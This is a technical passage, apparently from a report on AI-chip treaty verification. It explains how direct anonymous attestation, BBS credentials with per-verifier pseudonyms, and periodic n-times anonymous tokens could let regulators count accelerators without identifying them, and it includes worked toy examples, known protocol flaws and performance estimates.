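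The random k keeps the proof from revealing x, so the chip must never use the same k twice. If the chip reused k = 6 in a second proof with c = 7, s would be 5, and anyone could subtract one answer from the other and solve for x = 3.

### Why tags from different scopes do not match

In the toy group, anyone can find a chip's secret x by trying every exponent. On a real curve there are too many to try, and the discrete logarithm problem has no known practical solution on ordinary computers. But unlinkability requires more than keeping x hidden, because someone might be able to match two tags without finding x.

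The scheme therefore relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, someone who sees the bases B₁ and B₂ of two scopes and a chip's tag in the first, K₁ = x·B₁, cannot tell the chip's tag in the second, x·B₂, from a random point noticeably better than by guessing.

Camenisch and colleagues use this assumption to show that whole answers are unlinkable. They start with a chip that uses the same secret in every scope, then replace that secret with a fresh one, one scope at a time. Anyone who could notice a replacement could also break the assumption. After 24 replacements, a chip with 24 monthly scopes behaves like 24 unrelated chips, and an observer still cannot distinguish it from the original.

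The argument depends on how the chip turns the scope into a point. In the toy group, 4⁸ = 9, so anyone who knows the exponent 8 can convert December tags into January tags, for example 18⁸ = 16 and 8⁸ = 4. If the chip hashed each scope to a number h and used B = h·G, where G is a fixed public point, anyone could calculate the factor between any two bases and convert every tag. The hash function has to produce a point directly, so that nobody knows how one base relates to another.

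The choice of curve matters too, because on some curves anyone can use a pairing to match tags. If a pairing e accepts any two points, then e(B₁, K₂) = e(K₁, B₂) whenever the two tags come from the same secret. Designers avoid this by using curves with two separate groups of points, where a pairing takes one point from each group, and keeping all bases and tags in one group.

### Answers without a scope

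DAA also allows a chip to answer with an empty scope. In some versions, including *simTPM*, the signer then supplies the base along with its answer. If it picks a new random base each time, one chip can answer 10,000 times and produce 10,000 different tags. In the four-point version described above, the chip leaves out the tag. Either way, the verifier learns that some genuine chip answered but cannot count the chips.

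A verifier that wants a count must reject these answers. It must also require the exact text of the scope, since a single extra space after "2026" gives a different B and so a second set of tags. It must not reuse the scope from enrolment, because the issuer could then match a tag to a factory key.

### What the security definitions require

Bernhard and colleagues define the security of DAA through games in which an attacker tries to make the scheme fail in a particular way. The scheme is secure if every practical attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. The games cover the properties below, each of which matters directly for counting chips.

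| Property | What an attacker must be unable to do | What happens if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Tell which of two honest chips gave an answer | The verifier can track chips |
| Traceability to a secret | Give a valid answer that matches no enrolled secret | N is too high |
| Traceability by linking | Give two answers from one secret in one scope that do not link | N is too high |
| Non-frameability of a chip | Give an answer that appears to come from an honest chip that never gave it | N can include chips that did not answer |
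| Non-frameability of a link | Make answers from different secrets or scopes link | N can be too low |

In the anonymity game, the attacker may know the issuer's private key, but it may not request another answer from the same chip in the same scope, because the tags would match by design. Non-frameability must also hold against a dishonest issuer, but traceability to an enrolled secret cannot, because such an issuer can create phantom chips.

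Earlier definitions allowed schemes that were useless for counting. The 2004 definition compared DAA with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly, and called the scheme secure if no outside observer could tell the two apart. But the observer had no way to ask whether two answers linked, so the definition placed no requirement on linking. Bernhard and colleagues point out that the security proof would still hold if the linking procedure matched all answers or none. If 10,000 chips each answered twice, the count N would be 1 in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

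Some later definitions used security games but did not test whether the linking procedure matched answers that should not be linked. A procedure that always declared a match could therefore still satisfy those definitions.

Because of the gap in the 2004 definition, a signature made for a named scope would also pass as a signature with an empty scope in the scheme that manufacturers had already put into millions of computers. Someone could turn a linkable answer into an apparently unlinkable one that the chip had never signed. This could make a verifier miscount if it accepted both kinds of answer, but not if it always required a named scope. Bernhard and colleagues say that including the scope in the proof's hash fixes the problem, and that even a single bit showing whether the scope is empty would be enough.

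Bernhard and colleagues' games treat the chip and its host as one party, either honest or dishonest. This simplification is serious for a data centre, where the main concern is an honest chip in a dishonest operator's computer. They discuss this case only informally. Camenisch and colleagues use a definition that treats the chip and host separately, and prove that a dishonest host cannot produce more signatures than its chip has authorised. They also cover the opposite case, in which the host is honest but a dishonest chip could reveal its own identity.

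### Flaws in the TPM 2.0 interface

Version 2.0 of the TPM standard moved DAA to elliptic curves and split signing into a few general commands, which a host can use to build several kinds of DAA signature. Researchers found two serious faults in these commands, and in 2017 Camenisch and colleagues proposed a fix for both.

The first fault was that the host could give the TPM any point g and learn x·g. This makes the secret x easier to recover, because the host can feed each result back in to get x²·g, x³·g and so on. In the worst case, security on a 256-bit curve of the kind TPMs use could fall from 128 bits to 85, so an attacker would need about nine trillion times fewer steps. A TPM that processes four requests a second can handle only about 1.3 billion in ten years, which would reduce security by at most around 15 bits. Still, the operator has good reason to try, since they could use a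 copied secret to answer in the real chip's place.

The same fault also put the anonymity of answers without a scope at risk. An attacker who took over a host could submit the random bases from old answers to its TPM and identify the answers that TPM had given by checking which results matched.

In the repaired interface, the host supplies text and the TPM hashes it to a point, so the host can no longer choose a convenient point. This restores the anonymity of old unscoped answers, provided that the scheme does not use tags for revocation. It does not restore the anonymity of scoped tags, because anyone who controls the host can have the chip answer again in an old scope and compare the new tag with stored ones. An inspector with access to a machine could do this too, unless the chip blocks signing for past months.

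The other fault was in the published proof that a host cannot sign a message without the TPM's approval. Camenisch and colleagues thought the claim was impossible to prove for the interface as it stood. An earlier proposal had the TPM add its own random number to each signature. That made a proof possible but created a hidden channel, because a tampered TPM could put its encrypted serial number in place of the random number. The signature would look normal, but anyone with the decryption key could identify the chip.

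This would be a danger in a treaty, where the chip maker may be under the authority of a rival state. In the repair, the TPM commits to its number before the host chooses another, and the signature uses a combination of the two. The combination has a 1 wherever the two binary numbers differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. An honest host picks its number at random, so the combination is random whatever the TPM chose.

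The repair changes existing commands only slightly and adds no new ones. By the time the paper appeared, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of the changes and was reviewing the others. Whitefield, Chen and colleagues later examined the standard elliptic-curve version of DAA with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols automatically. They found that if an attacker compromised a single TPM, the protocol's authentication and secrecy guarantees would fail for all TPMs. They proposed a small fix and verified it with the same tool.

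This history suggests that adapting DAA for AI chips could introduce new faults. The tag formula has stayed essentially the same since 2004, and the faults have come from definitions, commands and missing checks. A new version for GPUs would need its own proof and probably several years of outside scrutiny.

### What it costs to check 100,000 chips

Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) built Scrappy, a system based on DAA that comes close to a monthly chip count. It lets a website limit how often each visitor uses it, without identifying the visitor. The scope consists of the website's name and a time window, which is one minute in their tests. The website rejects any tag it has already seen in that window, and deletes its list of tags when the window ends.

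A TPM took 236 milliseconds to sign. A small USB security token without special hardware for DAA took 2.8 seconds, and a smartphone took 23 milliseconds. On the website's server, one processor core took 73.7 milliseconds to verify a signature, or 84.1 milliseconds including the search through 100,000 earlier tags.

With these figures, checking one answer from each of 100,000 chips would take

100,000 × 84.1 milliseconds = 8,410 seconds,

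or about two hours and 20 minutes on one core. Their server had 64 cores, so it would finish in a little over two minutes if the work divided evenly. Each exchange uses 679 bytes, which adds up to 68 megabytes for all the chips. Ten million chips would keep the same server busy for less than four hours.

Signing takes even less time overall because all the chips sign in parallel. Even if the security processor in an AI chip were as slow as the USB token, each monthly answer would take only three seconds. *Direct Anonymous Attestation with Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reduces the TPM's work to a single multiplication of a point, with or without a tag, and estimates that this is about twice as fast as earlier schemes for TPM 2.0. That is no more work than an ordinary digital signature requires, and the TPM can do the multiplication in advance.

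The estimate for 100,000 chips may be somewhat low. The TPM that Akama and colleagues used supports only one suitable curve, and they note that experts recommend a larger, slower one for security. *Scrappy* also signs an empty message, whereas a regulator would want the message to include the chip's firmware version and the verifier's challenge. Checking those adds very little time. Even if verification took ten times as long, a single server could check 100,000 chips in under half an hour, so computing time is no reason to reject scoped tags.

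TPMs already support DAA, so the TPM version of *Scrappy* needs no new hardware. A regulator could use it today to count servers, but not AI chips, because the TPM is on the server's motherboard. A server with eight GPUs produces one tag, and it would still produce one if someone removed all eight.

### Intel's EPID and its retirement

Intel built Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a relative of DAA, into its chipsets and processors. Camenisch and colleagues trace EPID to Brickell and Li's *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources* (2010), which made the security chip's part of the work about five times more efficient than in the previous scheme. Intel used EPID for attestation in Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and lets it prove to a remote party which code it is running.

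In EPID's unlinkable mode, the processor used a random base for each signature. In its linkable mode, the base came from a name associated with the service requesting the attestation, so the service could recognise repeated answers from the same processor and count distinct processors. Each processor's tag stayed the same for as long as the service kept that name, since the scheme did not change tags monthly.

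EPID also introduced a way to block a chip whose secret nobody has published. When a verifier catches a chip misbehaving, it puts one of that chip's old tags on a list, and every chip that answers later has to prove that its secret did not produce that tag. In the toy example, suppose the verifier lists the December tag 8. The chip with secret 3 computes 4³ = 18 and proves that this differs from 8, without revealing 3 or 18. The chip with secret 7 gets 8 and cannot complete the proof. Every chip has to give a separate proof for each tag on the list, so the method works best with short lists.

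Intel withdrew EPID in stages. Its Xeon Scalable server processors from the third generation (Ice Lake) onward do not support it. In a support article last reviewed in October 2022, Intel said that data-centre customers had moved to attestation based on ECDSA, an ordinary digital signature scheme, mainly because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Intel shut down its EPID attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025, saying that many products using the service were no longer supported and that newer ones worked only with ECDSA. SGX remote attestation now relies solely on ECDSA certificates, and customers can check it with services on their own premises.

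Neither explanation involves a weakness in EPID's cryptography. The dependence on Intel came from how Intel ran its service, since anyone with the issuer's public key can check a DAA signature without contacting the issuer. Intel's data-centre customers also had little use for anonymity, because they were often checking machines they owned or rented. A state that has to report its chips to a rival is in a very different position, so EPID's retirement is weak evidence about whether treaty members would want scoped tags. It does mean treaty members could not get these tags from Intel's current server processors.

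## BBS credentials: separate pseudonyms for separate regulators

The four-point DAA credential certifies only a chip's secret. A verifier can learn from it that 10,000 genuine chips answered, but not how fast they are. A BBS credential also contains facts about the chip, called attributes, and a single signature covers them and the secret. The issuer might include the chip's performance class, memory size and month of manufacture. When the chip answers, it reveals only the attributes that the regulator asks for, and proves that the issuer signed them together with the secret used to compute its tag.

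BBS stands for Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who published the original scheme in 2004. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026) specifies a version based on improvements from 2023. One signature can cover any number of attributes and is always 80 bytes long.

### From Chaum to scope-exclusive pseudonyms

Kalos and Bernstein trace the idea of separate pseudonyms to David Chaum's 1985 article *Security without identification*. Chaum wanted people to use a different pseudonym with each organisation, so that organisations could not match their records. Each person would get only one pseudonym per organisation and would remain accountable for its use. Chaum's cryptography differed from that of today's schemes, but it also combined a secret with public information to make each pseudonym.

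In 2000, Anna Lysyanskaya and colleagues added protection against dishonest users and built practical pseudonyms from the discrete logarithm problem and zero-knowledge proofs. The jointly chosen chip secret used at enrolment follows their approach. ABC4Trust, a European research project, later gave names to several kinds of pseudonym:

- A verifiable pseudonym comes from a secret key.
- A certified pseudonym comes from a secret key that also underlies an issued credential.
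- A scope-exclusive pseudonym is the only one that a given key can produce for a given scope.

A chip count needs pseudonyms that are certified and scope-exclusive. Kalos and Bernstein's draft, *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, is designed to provide both properties. This section describes version 03, dated 29 June 2026.

### How the chip computes its answer

The chip holds its secret x, the random number s from its enrolment commitment, its attributes m₁ to m_L, and the credential. To make the credential, the issuer combines all these numbers into one point,

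V = P + m₁·H₁ + … + m_L·H_L + s·Q + x·J,

where P, Q, J and the H points are fixed and public. (The full formula has one more term, which covers the issuer's public key and a header.) The issuer never sees x or s, because the chip supplies the last two terms inside a commitment. The issuer then picks a random number e and uses its private number w to find the point A for which

(w + e)·A = V.

The credential is the pair A and e. Changing any attribute changes V, and nobody knows a practical way to find a matching A without w.

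The regulator sends the scope, which the draft calls a context identifier, along with a fresh random challenge and a list of the attributes it wants to see. The chip then does the following:

1. It hashes the scope to a point B and computes its tag K = x·B, as in DAA. (The draft also lets a chip hold several secrets, which gives a longer formula.)
2. It disguises the credential with two new random numbers, r₁ and r₂. It computes D = r₂·V, A′ = r₁r₂·A and V′ = r₁·D − e·A′. If the credential is genuine, then V′ = w·A′.
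3. It picks a random mask for every number it wants to hide, and computes some temporary points from the masks. The mask for x, called k, goes into two of these points, one for the credential and one for the tag.
4. It hashes the revealed attributes, the disguised credential, the temporary points, the tag, the scope and the regulator's challenge to get a number c.
5. For each hidden number it sends back the mask plus c times the number. For x, this is k + c·x.

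The chip therefore proves the credential and the tag together. As in DAA, both parts of the proof use the same response for x, which ties the tag to the certified secret.

Kalos and Bernstein require every regulator to run the same verification routine, even if chips obtain their credentials in different ways. The routine takes the issuer's public key, the scope, the tag, the revealed attributes and the proof. It rejects any point in the proof that is malformed, zero or outside the correct group. Then it rebuilds the temporary points from the responses, hashes everything again and checks that the result is c. Finally, it uses a pairing to check that V′ = w·A′, which shows that the issuer signed the credential.

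The routine returns only "valid" or "invalid". As in DAA, the regulator must separately check the scope and the challenge and look up the tag in its list.

### What the draft promises and what it still lacks

The draft lists four properties that pseudonyms add to BBS:

- The holder has an essentially unique pseudonym for each context, and the holder and verifier control what can be linked by choosing the context.
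- The issuer ensures that no two of its credentials share a secret, unless it deliberately reissues one.
- The issuer cannot use pseudonyms to track where a holder presents its credential.
- Verifiers that pool their records cannot link pseudonyms from different contexts.

The promise that secrets are unique does not limit a chip to one credential, so counting chips still requires the issuer's register of factory keys. The regulator must also set the context rather than let the holder choose it.

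The draft has no security proof. Its security section assumes an honest issuer, gives short advice on impersonation and Sybil attacks, and ends with the words "TODO Security". The draft also has only a placeholder where it should prove a claim about quantum computers. Looker and colleagues say that any document extending BBS in this way should include a detailed, peer-reviewed security analysis, so the draft does not yet meet their standard.

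The draft bases unlinkability on the discrete logarithm problem, although the scheme, like DAA, needs the stronger decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. This is probably imprecise wording and not a flaw in the scheme, because the draft keeps all tags in one of the curve's two groups.

The draft is also unfinished in smaller ways. It includes worked test cases for programmers to check their software against, but these have "undefined" where the secret should be. An editor warns in a note that a planned feature would change how the proofs work.

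The draft belongs to the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF)'s Crypto Forum Research Group, which studies cryptography for the internet. Its intended status is "informational", so the final version would not be a formal internet standard. Version 03 expires on 31 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces it. Kalos and Bernstein's previous revision, version 02 from September 2025, had nobody assigned to steer it to publication, according to its record.

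The core BBS scheme is further along than the pseudonym draft. By March 2025 it had passed an expert review and had several open-source implementations, Greg Bernstein reported in W3C's *Data Integrity meeting summary for 2025-03-14* (2025). The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is writing its own specification for using BBS in digital credentials. A week later, W3C (2025) recorded that the pseudonym draft needed more explanation before review. In January 2026, Bernstein called the core "fairly stable" but expected changes to the pseudonym draft's test cases, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Data Integrity 2026-01-16* (2026).

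### One chip, two regulators

Suppose regulators 1 and 2 both want to know how many class A accelerators with approved firmware a data centre runs. The issuer signed the performance class as an attribute at enrolment. Firmware needs different treatment because it changes. If the issuer signed "approved firmware" as an attribute, an operator could install other firmware and keep presenting the old credential.

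The chip can instead report its firmware version in the presentation header, which is text that the holder adds to each proof and in effect signs. The header also contains the regulator's challenge. Looker and colleagues warn against repeating a software build number in this header, since a rare number could link a chip's answers. To avoid this, the chip could check its version against a list that the regulators have signed and report only that the version is on the list.

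The small group of numbers from the DAA example can show what each regulator records. Suppose regulator 1's scope for December hashes to 2 and regulator 2's to 13. Three chips, with secrets 3, 7 and 4, answer both regulators. The regulators see everything in this table except the secrets.

| Chip secret (hidden) | Revealed facts | Tag at regulator 1 | Tag at regulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Class A, approved firmware | 8 | 12 |
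| 7 | Class A, approved firmware | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | Class B, approved firmware | 16 | 18 |

Each regulator counts two chips in class A and one in class B. With the real curve in place of this tiny group, regulators who compare their files cannot tell whether tag 8 belongs with tag 12 or tag 9 unless the chips give their secrets to a monitor, which the draft allows. But they can match tags 16 and 18 immediately, without breaking the cryptography, because the chip revealed its class and no other chip in the data centre is in class B.

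### From a count to computing capacity

Counting by class lets a regulator estimate total computing capacity. Let N_c be the distinct count in class c, and p_c the lowest performance that a chip in that class can have. Then the chips that answered have a combined capacity of at least

N₁·p₁ + N₂·p₂ + N₃·p₃ + …

The table gives an example with 10,000 chips. One petaflop per second is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second.

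| Class | Petaflops per second per chip | Distinct tags | Petaflops per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| B | 2.5 | 3,000 | 7,500 |
| C | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| All | | 10,000 | 18,500 |

Without the classes, the regulator would know only that the total lay between 10,000 and 50,000. Class C makes up a tenth of the chips but 27 per cent of the capacity, so an operator hiding capacity would do best to leave its class C chips disconnected. A regulator with production records should therefore compare them with the tags class by class. These figures are for peak performance, and how much of it a training run can use depends on the network between the chips and on the software.

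The operator cannot move a chip into a different class, because the issuer signed the class together with the chip's secret. The issuer has to choose how wide to make the classes, since narrower classes give a tighter estimate but reveal more about each chip to the regulator.

Another extension of BBS could remove that choice. Bormann (2026), in *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs*, lets the holder show a commitment to a hidden attribute instead of the attribute itself. If chip i has performance pᵢ, its commitment is pᵢ·G + sᵢ·H, where G and H are public points and sᵢ is a fresh random number. These commitments can be added. A regulator that adds one commitment for each distinct tag gets

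(p₁ + p₂ + …)·G + (s₁ + s₂ + …)·H.

The operator can then reveal the two sums in brackets. The regulator checks that they fit and learns the exact total capacity, but not the performance of any single chip. The operator cannot give a false total, because it would need to know how G and H are related. This works only if the issuer signs the performance as a plain number rather than as hashed text, which Bormann's format allows. The feature that might still change Kalos and Bernstein's proofs is this kind of commitment, so the pseudonym draft may gain it.

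Bormann's format also includes range proofs, which would suit a rule with a threshold. The chip proves that its hidden performance lies between two limits by committing to the binary digits of the difference between its performance and a limit. A range of 1,024 possible values takes ten digits, and their commitments alone add 480 bytes. The regulator can then sort chips into those above and below the threshold, without distinguishing them any further.

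### How attributes shrink the crowd

A tag hides a chip among all the chips that look the same to the regulator, and each revealed attribute makes that group smaller. Suppose there are 10,000 chips, with attributes spread evenly and independently among them.

| Attributes revealed | Average crowd |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Performance class (4 values) | 2,500 |
| Also memory size (5 values) | 500 |
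| Also month of manufacture (12 values) | 42 |
| Also country of first sale (20 values) | 2 |

The last row has 4,800 possible combinations for 10,000 chips. About 1,250 chips would each have a combination that no other chip shares, and the regulators could match those chips' tags as easily as the class B chip's tags above. Real fleets are less evenly spread across combinations because operators tend to buy thousands of identical chips at once. Most chips therefore share their combination with many others, but a few prototypes and replacement parts remain exposed.

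Regulators should therefore ask for only the attributes the rule requires, and they should all ask for the same ones. If regulator 1 asks for class and memory size while regulator 2 asks for class and month, each chip in either file shares its disclosed values with a fairly large crowd of other chips. But an operator that cannot predict how the regulators will later combine their files should plan for the crowd that remains after they combine them and add what they know from invoices and inspections.

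A chip can stand out even if it reveals no attributes. Looker and colleagues note that a proof discloses the total number of signed attributes and the position of each revealed one. The issuer's public key and the credential's header are also visible. If a chip maker signed 12 attributes for one customer and five for everyone else, or used a separate key for each customer, every proof would show whose chip it was. Looker and colleagues recommend padding all attribute lists to the same length and using one key for a large group. Bormann fills unused positions with a fixed dummy value so that all credentials of one type have the same layout.

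### Size and speed

The size of a proof follows from its contents. On BLS12-381, the curve the draft uses, a point takes 48 bytes and a number takes 32. Every proof contains the three points A′, V′ and D, three responses about the disguised credential, and the number c:

3 × 48 + 4 × 32 = 272 bytes.

Each hidden value adds one 32-byte response to the proof. At least two values are always hidden, the chip secret x and the random number s, so the smallest proof with a pseudonym is 336 bytes. The proof has this length in a test case in the draft that reveals every attribute. The tag takes another 48 bytes.

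Suppose a credential has five attributes: performance class, exact performance, memory size, month of manufacture and country of first sale. If the chip reveals only its class, it hides the other four attributes, x and s, so the proof takes 272 + 6 × 32 = 464 bytes. The tag brings the total to 512 bytes. Answers from 100,000 chips would take 51 megabytes, not counting the scope and the state report. That is somewhat less than the DAA-based Scrappy would need.

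On an Apple M1 Pro laptop, one open-source library takes 3.3 milliseconds to make a BBS proof and 4.5 milliseconds to check it. The test used a credential with two attributes, revealed one, and included no pseudonym. Adding a pseudonym and five more hidden values might raise these times to about 5 and 7 milliseconds. At 7 milliseconds each, one processor core would check 100,000 chips in under 12 minutes.

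Making a proof requires only point multiplications, with no pairings. The five-attribute example takes 15 multiplications per answer if the chip has stored V. Even a security processor a thousand times slower than the laptop would finish in about five seconds, which is fast enough for a monthly report.

### Compared with direct anonymous attestation

| | Direct anonymous attestation | BBS with pseudonyms |
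|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in the chip | 1 in the most efficient version, with the host doing the rest | 15 in the example, if the chip does everything |
| Attributes | None in the four-point version | Any number, each revealed or hidden |
| Standards | Part of the TPM standard | Core and pseudonym drafts at the IRTF; W3C specification in preparation |
| Maturity | In hundreds of millions of TPMs, with nearly two decades of published faults and repairs | Core scheme reviewed and fairly stable; pseudonyms without a published proof |

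The two are more closely related than they appear in the table. The other version of DAA that Camenisch and colleagues describe uses a near relative of BBS as its credential and already divides the work between TPM and host. A designer could start from that version and take the attributes and data formats from the newer drafts. This seems safer than using the pseudonym draft as it stands, because the DAA version has a security proof that covers a dishonest host.

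Standards work outside the IRTF may also speed things up. Tessaro, a cryptographer who works on BBS, lists two standards from the International Organization for Standardization that cover it, one on anonymous signatures and one on credentials with attributes. W3C's *Data Integrity BBS Cryptosuites v1.0* is still a candidate draft, and W3C requires two independent implementations of every feature before the draft can advance. These groups are concerned mainly with people's digital identity documents, and none of them is writing for AI chips.

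### What an accelerator would need

An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 can already sign with a protected key. To run the pseudonym draft, it would also need protected storage for x, a good source of random numbers, and software for arithmetic on BLS12-381. Because the operator has physical access to the chip, that software must not leak x through its timing or power use. The chip's security firmware would also have to write the presentation header from its own measurements, so that the operator could not insert a false firmware report. The designs are proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a firmware update could add all this to existing chips.

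The host could do most of the arithmetic. Only three of the 15 multiplications in the example involve x or its mask k: x·B, k·B and k·J. The chip could do these, compute c itself to confirm which state report it is signing, and return k + c·x. The host could do the other 12, because the attributes and credential are not enough to produce a valid response without x. The draft does not specify such a split, and the faults in the TPM 2.0 interface show that it is easy to get wrong.

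If the host held x and did everything, the count would still be right, but the operator could write any state report it wanted, as it could with a copied secret.

Bormann's format offers a way around this using the signing keys chips already have. The issuer includes the chip's ordinary public key among the hidden attributes. For each answer, the chip signs the presentation header with that key, and the host proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature from the key in the credential. The regulator sees neither the key nor the signature. The host could hold x and do all the BBS arithmetic, but it could not answer without the chip's signature. The chip would need only firmware that signs its state report in the right form, with no new cryptography.

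Bormann defines this only for 256-bit ECDSA P-256 keys, but the H100 has a 384-bit key. Bormann also notes that the first version, from 30 June 2026, leaves open which zero-knowledge proof to use. The format has no pseudonyms, so someone would have to combine it with Kalos and Bernstein's draft. That may happen for reasons unrelated to counting chips. In the January 2026 meeting, participants said that European identity schemes require credentials to be tied to hardware keys, and Bernstein thought that combining pseudonyms with such keys would be a strong application.

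A more general kind of zero-knowledge proof could work directly with a chip's existing certificate, without a BBS credential. Tessaro describes such proofs as more flexible than BBS but slower and more complex. The slowness may be acceptable here because the host has a powerful processor and a month to produce each answer. The complexity is a bigger concern for states that need to inspect every line of the software.

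A separate security processor could also hold x and run the whole scheme, which would avoid changes to the accelerator. But the regulator would then be counting security processors rather than accelerators, and an operator could disconnect a processor from its accelerator and keep using it to respond. To prevent this, the processor would have to require a fresh signature from its own accelerator before each response, or the two would have to be sealed in the same enclosure.

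## Tokens that a chip can use only once per counting period

A repeating tag lets a regulator recognise a chip that answers again within the same scope. Limiting the number of answers each chip can give is another way to stop one chip from being counted as many. Each chip can give up to n answers per epoch, and nobody can tell which answers came from the same chip. A chip that exceeds this limit has to repeat a number that the regulator has already seen.

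*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) calls this periodic n-times anonymous authentication. One of its examples is a sensor in a car that warns a traffic service about dangerous roads. The service should not learn where each driver has been, but it has to stop someone who captures one sensor from flooding it with false reports. Similarly, a regulator that counts chips has to prevent one chip from being counted many times without learning which chip it is.

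### How a chip computes its serial numbers

At enrolment, the issuer signs two secret numbers for each chip without seeing either. The first, x, is the jointly chosen chip secret. The second, y, is the private half of a key pair, and the issuer keeps the public half, Y = y·G, in its register. The chip never needs to contact the issuer again, because its allowance renews automatically every epoch.

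To answer in December, the chip does the following:

1. It picks a counter value j between 1 and n that it has not yet used in December, and combines the month and j into one number, c.
2. It computes the serial number S = (1/(x + c))·G. Here 1/(x + c) is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by x + c, with the usual wrapping around.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the issuer signed x, that S comes from x, the month and some counter value, and that this value lies between 1 and n. The proof does not reveal the value.

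The regulator checks the proof and looks for S in its list for December. If S is already there, the chip has used that counter value before, and the regulator does not count the answer again. Dachman-Soled, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Anonymous Outsourced Statekeeping with Reduced Server Storage*, call this a strike-list and note that anonymous web tokens already rely on such lists. For 100,000 chips with four answers each, at 48 bytes per serial number, the list takes about 19 megabytes.

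The division in step 2 makes S look random while keeping it easy to prove correct. Multiplying both sides by x + c gives (x + c)·S = G, and the chip can prove that it holds numbers that satisfy this equation. Unlinkability depends on an assumption closely related to the one used for repeating tags.

### One answer or four

The group of eleven numbers from the earlier examples can show the difference between n = 1 and n = 4. Let G be 2, and let the secrets of two chips be 2 and 6. For December, let c equal the counter value. For the chip with secret 2 and counter value 1, x + c = 3. Exponents wrap around at 11, so 3 × 4 = 12 becomes 1, and 1/3 is therefore 4. The serial number is 2⁴ = 16.

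| Chip secret | Counter 1 | Counter 2 | Counter 3 | Counter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 13 | 9 | 12 |

If n = 1, the chips can use only the first column. The chip with secret 2 shows 16 every time it answers in December, so its serial number is a repeating tag computed with a different formula, and the regulator gets an exact count.

If n = 4, the regulator might receive 16, 6, 3 and 12. These come from two chips, but they could equally have come from one chip that answered four times or from four chips that answered once. Let U be the number of different valid serial numbers in an epoch, and N the number of chips that answered. Then

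U/n ≤ N ≤ U.

If each chip can answer up to four times per counting period (n = 4), 10,000 serial numbers could come from anywhere between 2,500 and 10,000 chips. A regulator that needs a safe lower bound can credit the operator with only 2,500. An operator with 10,000 chips can get full credit by having each chip answer four times, which produces 40,000 serial numbers. But if 2 per cent of those answers are lost, the bound drops to 9,800, even if at least one answer from every chip arrives.

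An allowance above one suits a website that wants to limit requests and does not need to know how many visitors made them. It is of little use to a regulator that is counting chips. A regulator that wants four reports a month can define four weekly scopes with n = 1 and get an exact count each week.

A larger allowance also costs more. Camenisch and colleagues measure cost in exponentiations, the counterpart of multiplying a point on a curve. Answering takes 35 of them, or 13 if n = 1, when the chip no longer has to prove anything about a counter. Checking an answer takes 20 or 8. For 100,000 chips that use their full allowance, the regulator needs

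100,000 × 8 = 800,000 exponentiations if n = 1, and

400,000 × 20 = 8,000,000 if n = 4.

At an assumed 5 milliseconds each, that takes 67 minutes or 11 hours on one processor core. Either is short enough for a monthly count. An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen allowed only one answer per period, and the device needed over 1,400 exponentiations to keep the chance of cheating below one in a million.

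### Penalties for overuse

Camenisch and colleagues also make overuse reveal the offender, a feature that a designer could leave out. The regulator sends a fresh random number R with each request, and the chip returns an extra value along with its serial number:

F = Y + R·W.

Y is the chip's registered public key. The chip computes a secret point W from x, the month and the counter value in the same way as S, but with a different code. The zero-knowledge proof shows that F is correct.

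Suppose, using ordinary numbers, that Y = 20 and W = 7. If the regulator sends R = 3, then F = 20 + 3 × 7 = 41. Knowing F and R reveals nothing about Y, because every possible Y fits some value of W. If the chip uses the same counter value again and the regulator sends R = 5, then F = 20 + 5 × 7 = 55. F has risen by 14 and R by 2, so W = 14 / 2 = 7 and Y = 41 − 3 × 7 = 20. The issuer's register shows which chip has that key.

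The penalty is aimed at copied secrets. Repeating tags keep copies from inflating the count, but they do not show which chip the secret came from. The penalty reveals that chip, so inspectors can examine it and the issuer can revoke its credential. However, the penalty catches only careless cheats, because an operator that lets just one copy answer each month never repeats a serial number.

In one extension, each chip deposits an encrypted copy of x with the issuer at enrolment, and overuse reveals the key that decrypts it. A single repeat therefore lets the issuer compute all of that chip's serial numbers, past and future, and trace its whole reporting history.

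An honest chip can also trigger the penalty. The chip might lose its record of used counter values in a power failure, or answer again because its first reply seemed to get lost. The regulator could also cause a repeat deliberately, by claiming that an answer never arrived and asking again with a new R, or by reusing the text of an old epoch. Camenisch and colleagues warn that reusing an epoch would make honest devices look like clones, and suggest that a device check that its clock has not gone backwards. In a data centre, the chip would need its own protected record of past epochs, because the operator controls the host's clock.

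They also offer "glitch protection", which tolerates a set number of repeats. If three repeats are allowed per year, a chip's first three would reveal only a pseudonym that links them to each other, and the fourth would reveal the chip's public key. Each answer requires more resources as the number of allowed repeats grows.

The penalty seems a poor fit for a regulator that has promised not to identify chips. The count doesn't need it, because the regulator can ignore repeated serial numbers, and the penalty would give the regulator a way to break its promise while blaming the chip. A treaty could still include it if the members agreed in advance that cloned chips lose their anonymity. The chips' firmware would then have to block any reuse of a counter value, so that only a copied secret or a faulty chip could trigger the penalty.

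### Anonymous counting tokens

In the scheme above, the regulator enforces the limit when it receives an answer, but the issuer can instead enforce it when handing out tokens. *Anonymous Counting Tokens* (Benhamouda, Raykova and Seth, 2023) presents schemes of both kinds. Its example comes from Google's Privacy Sandbox, an online advertising project that needed to count the users in each interest group without learning which groups any one user had joined.

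A chip first registers a public key with the issuer. To get a token, it identifies itself and asks the issuer to sign a message that the issuer cannot read. For a chip count, the message would be the scope, such as "Inspectorate, December 2026". The chip later shows the regulator the scope and the signature without identifying itself, and the issuer cannot match the token to the request.

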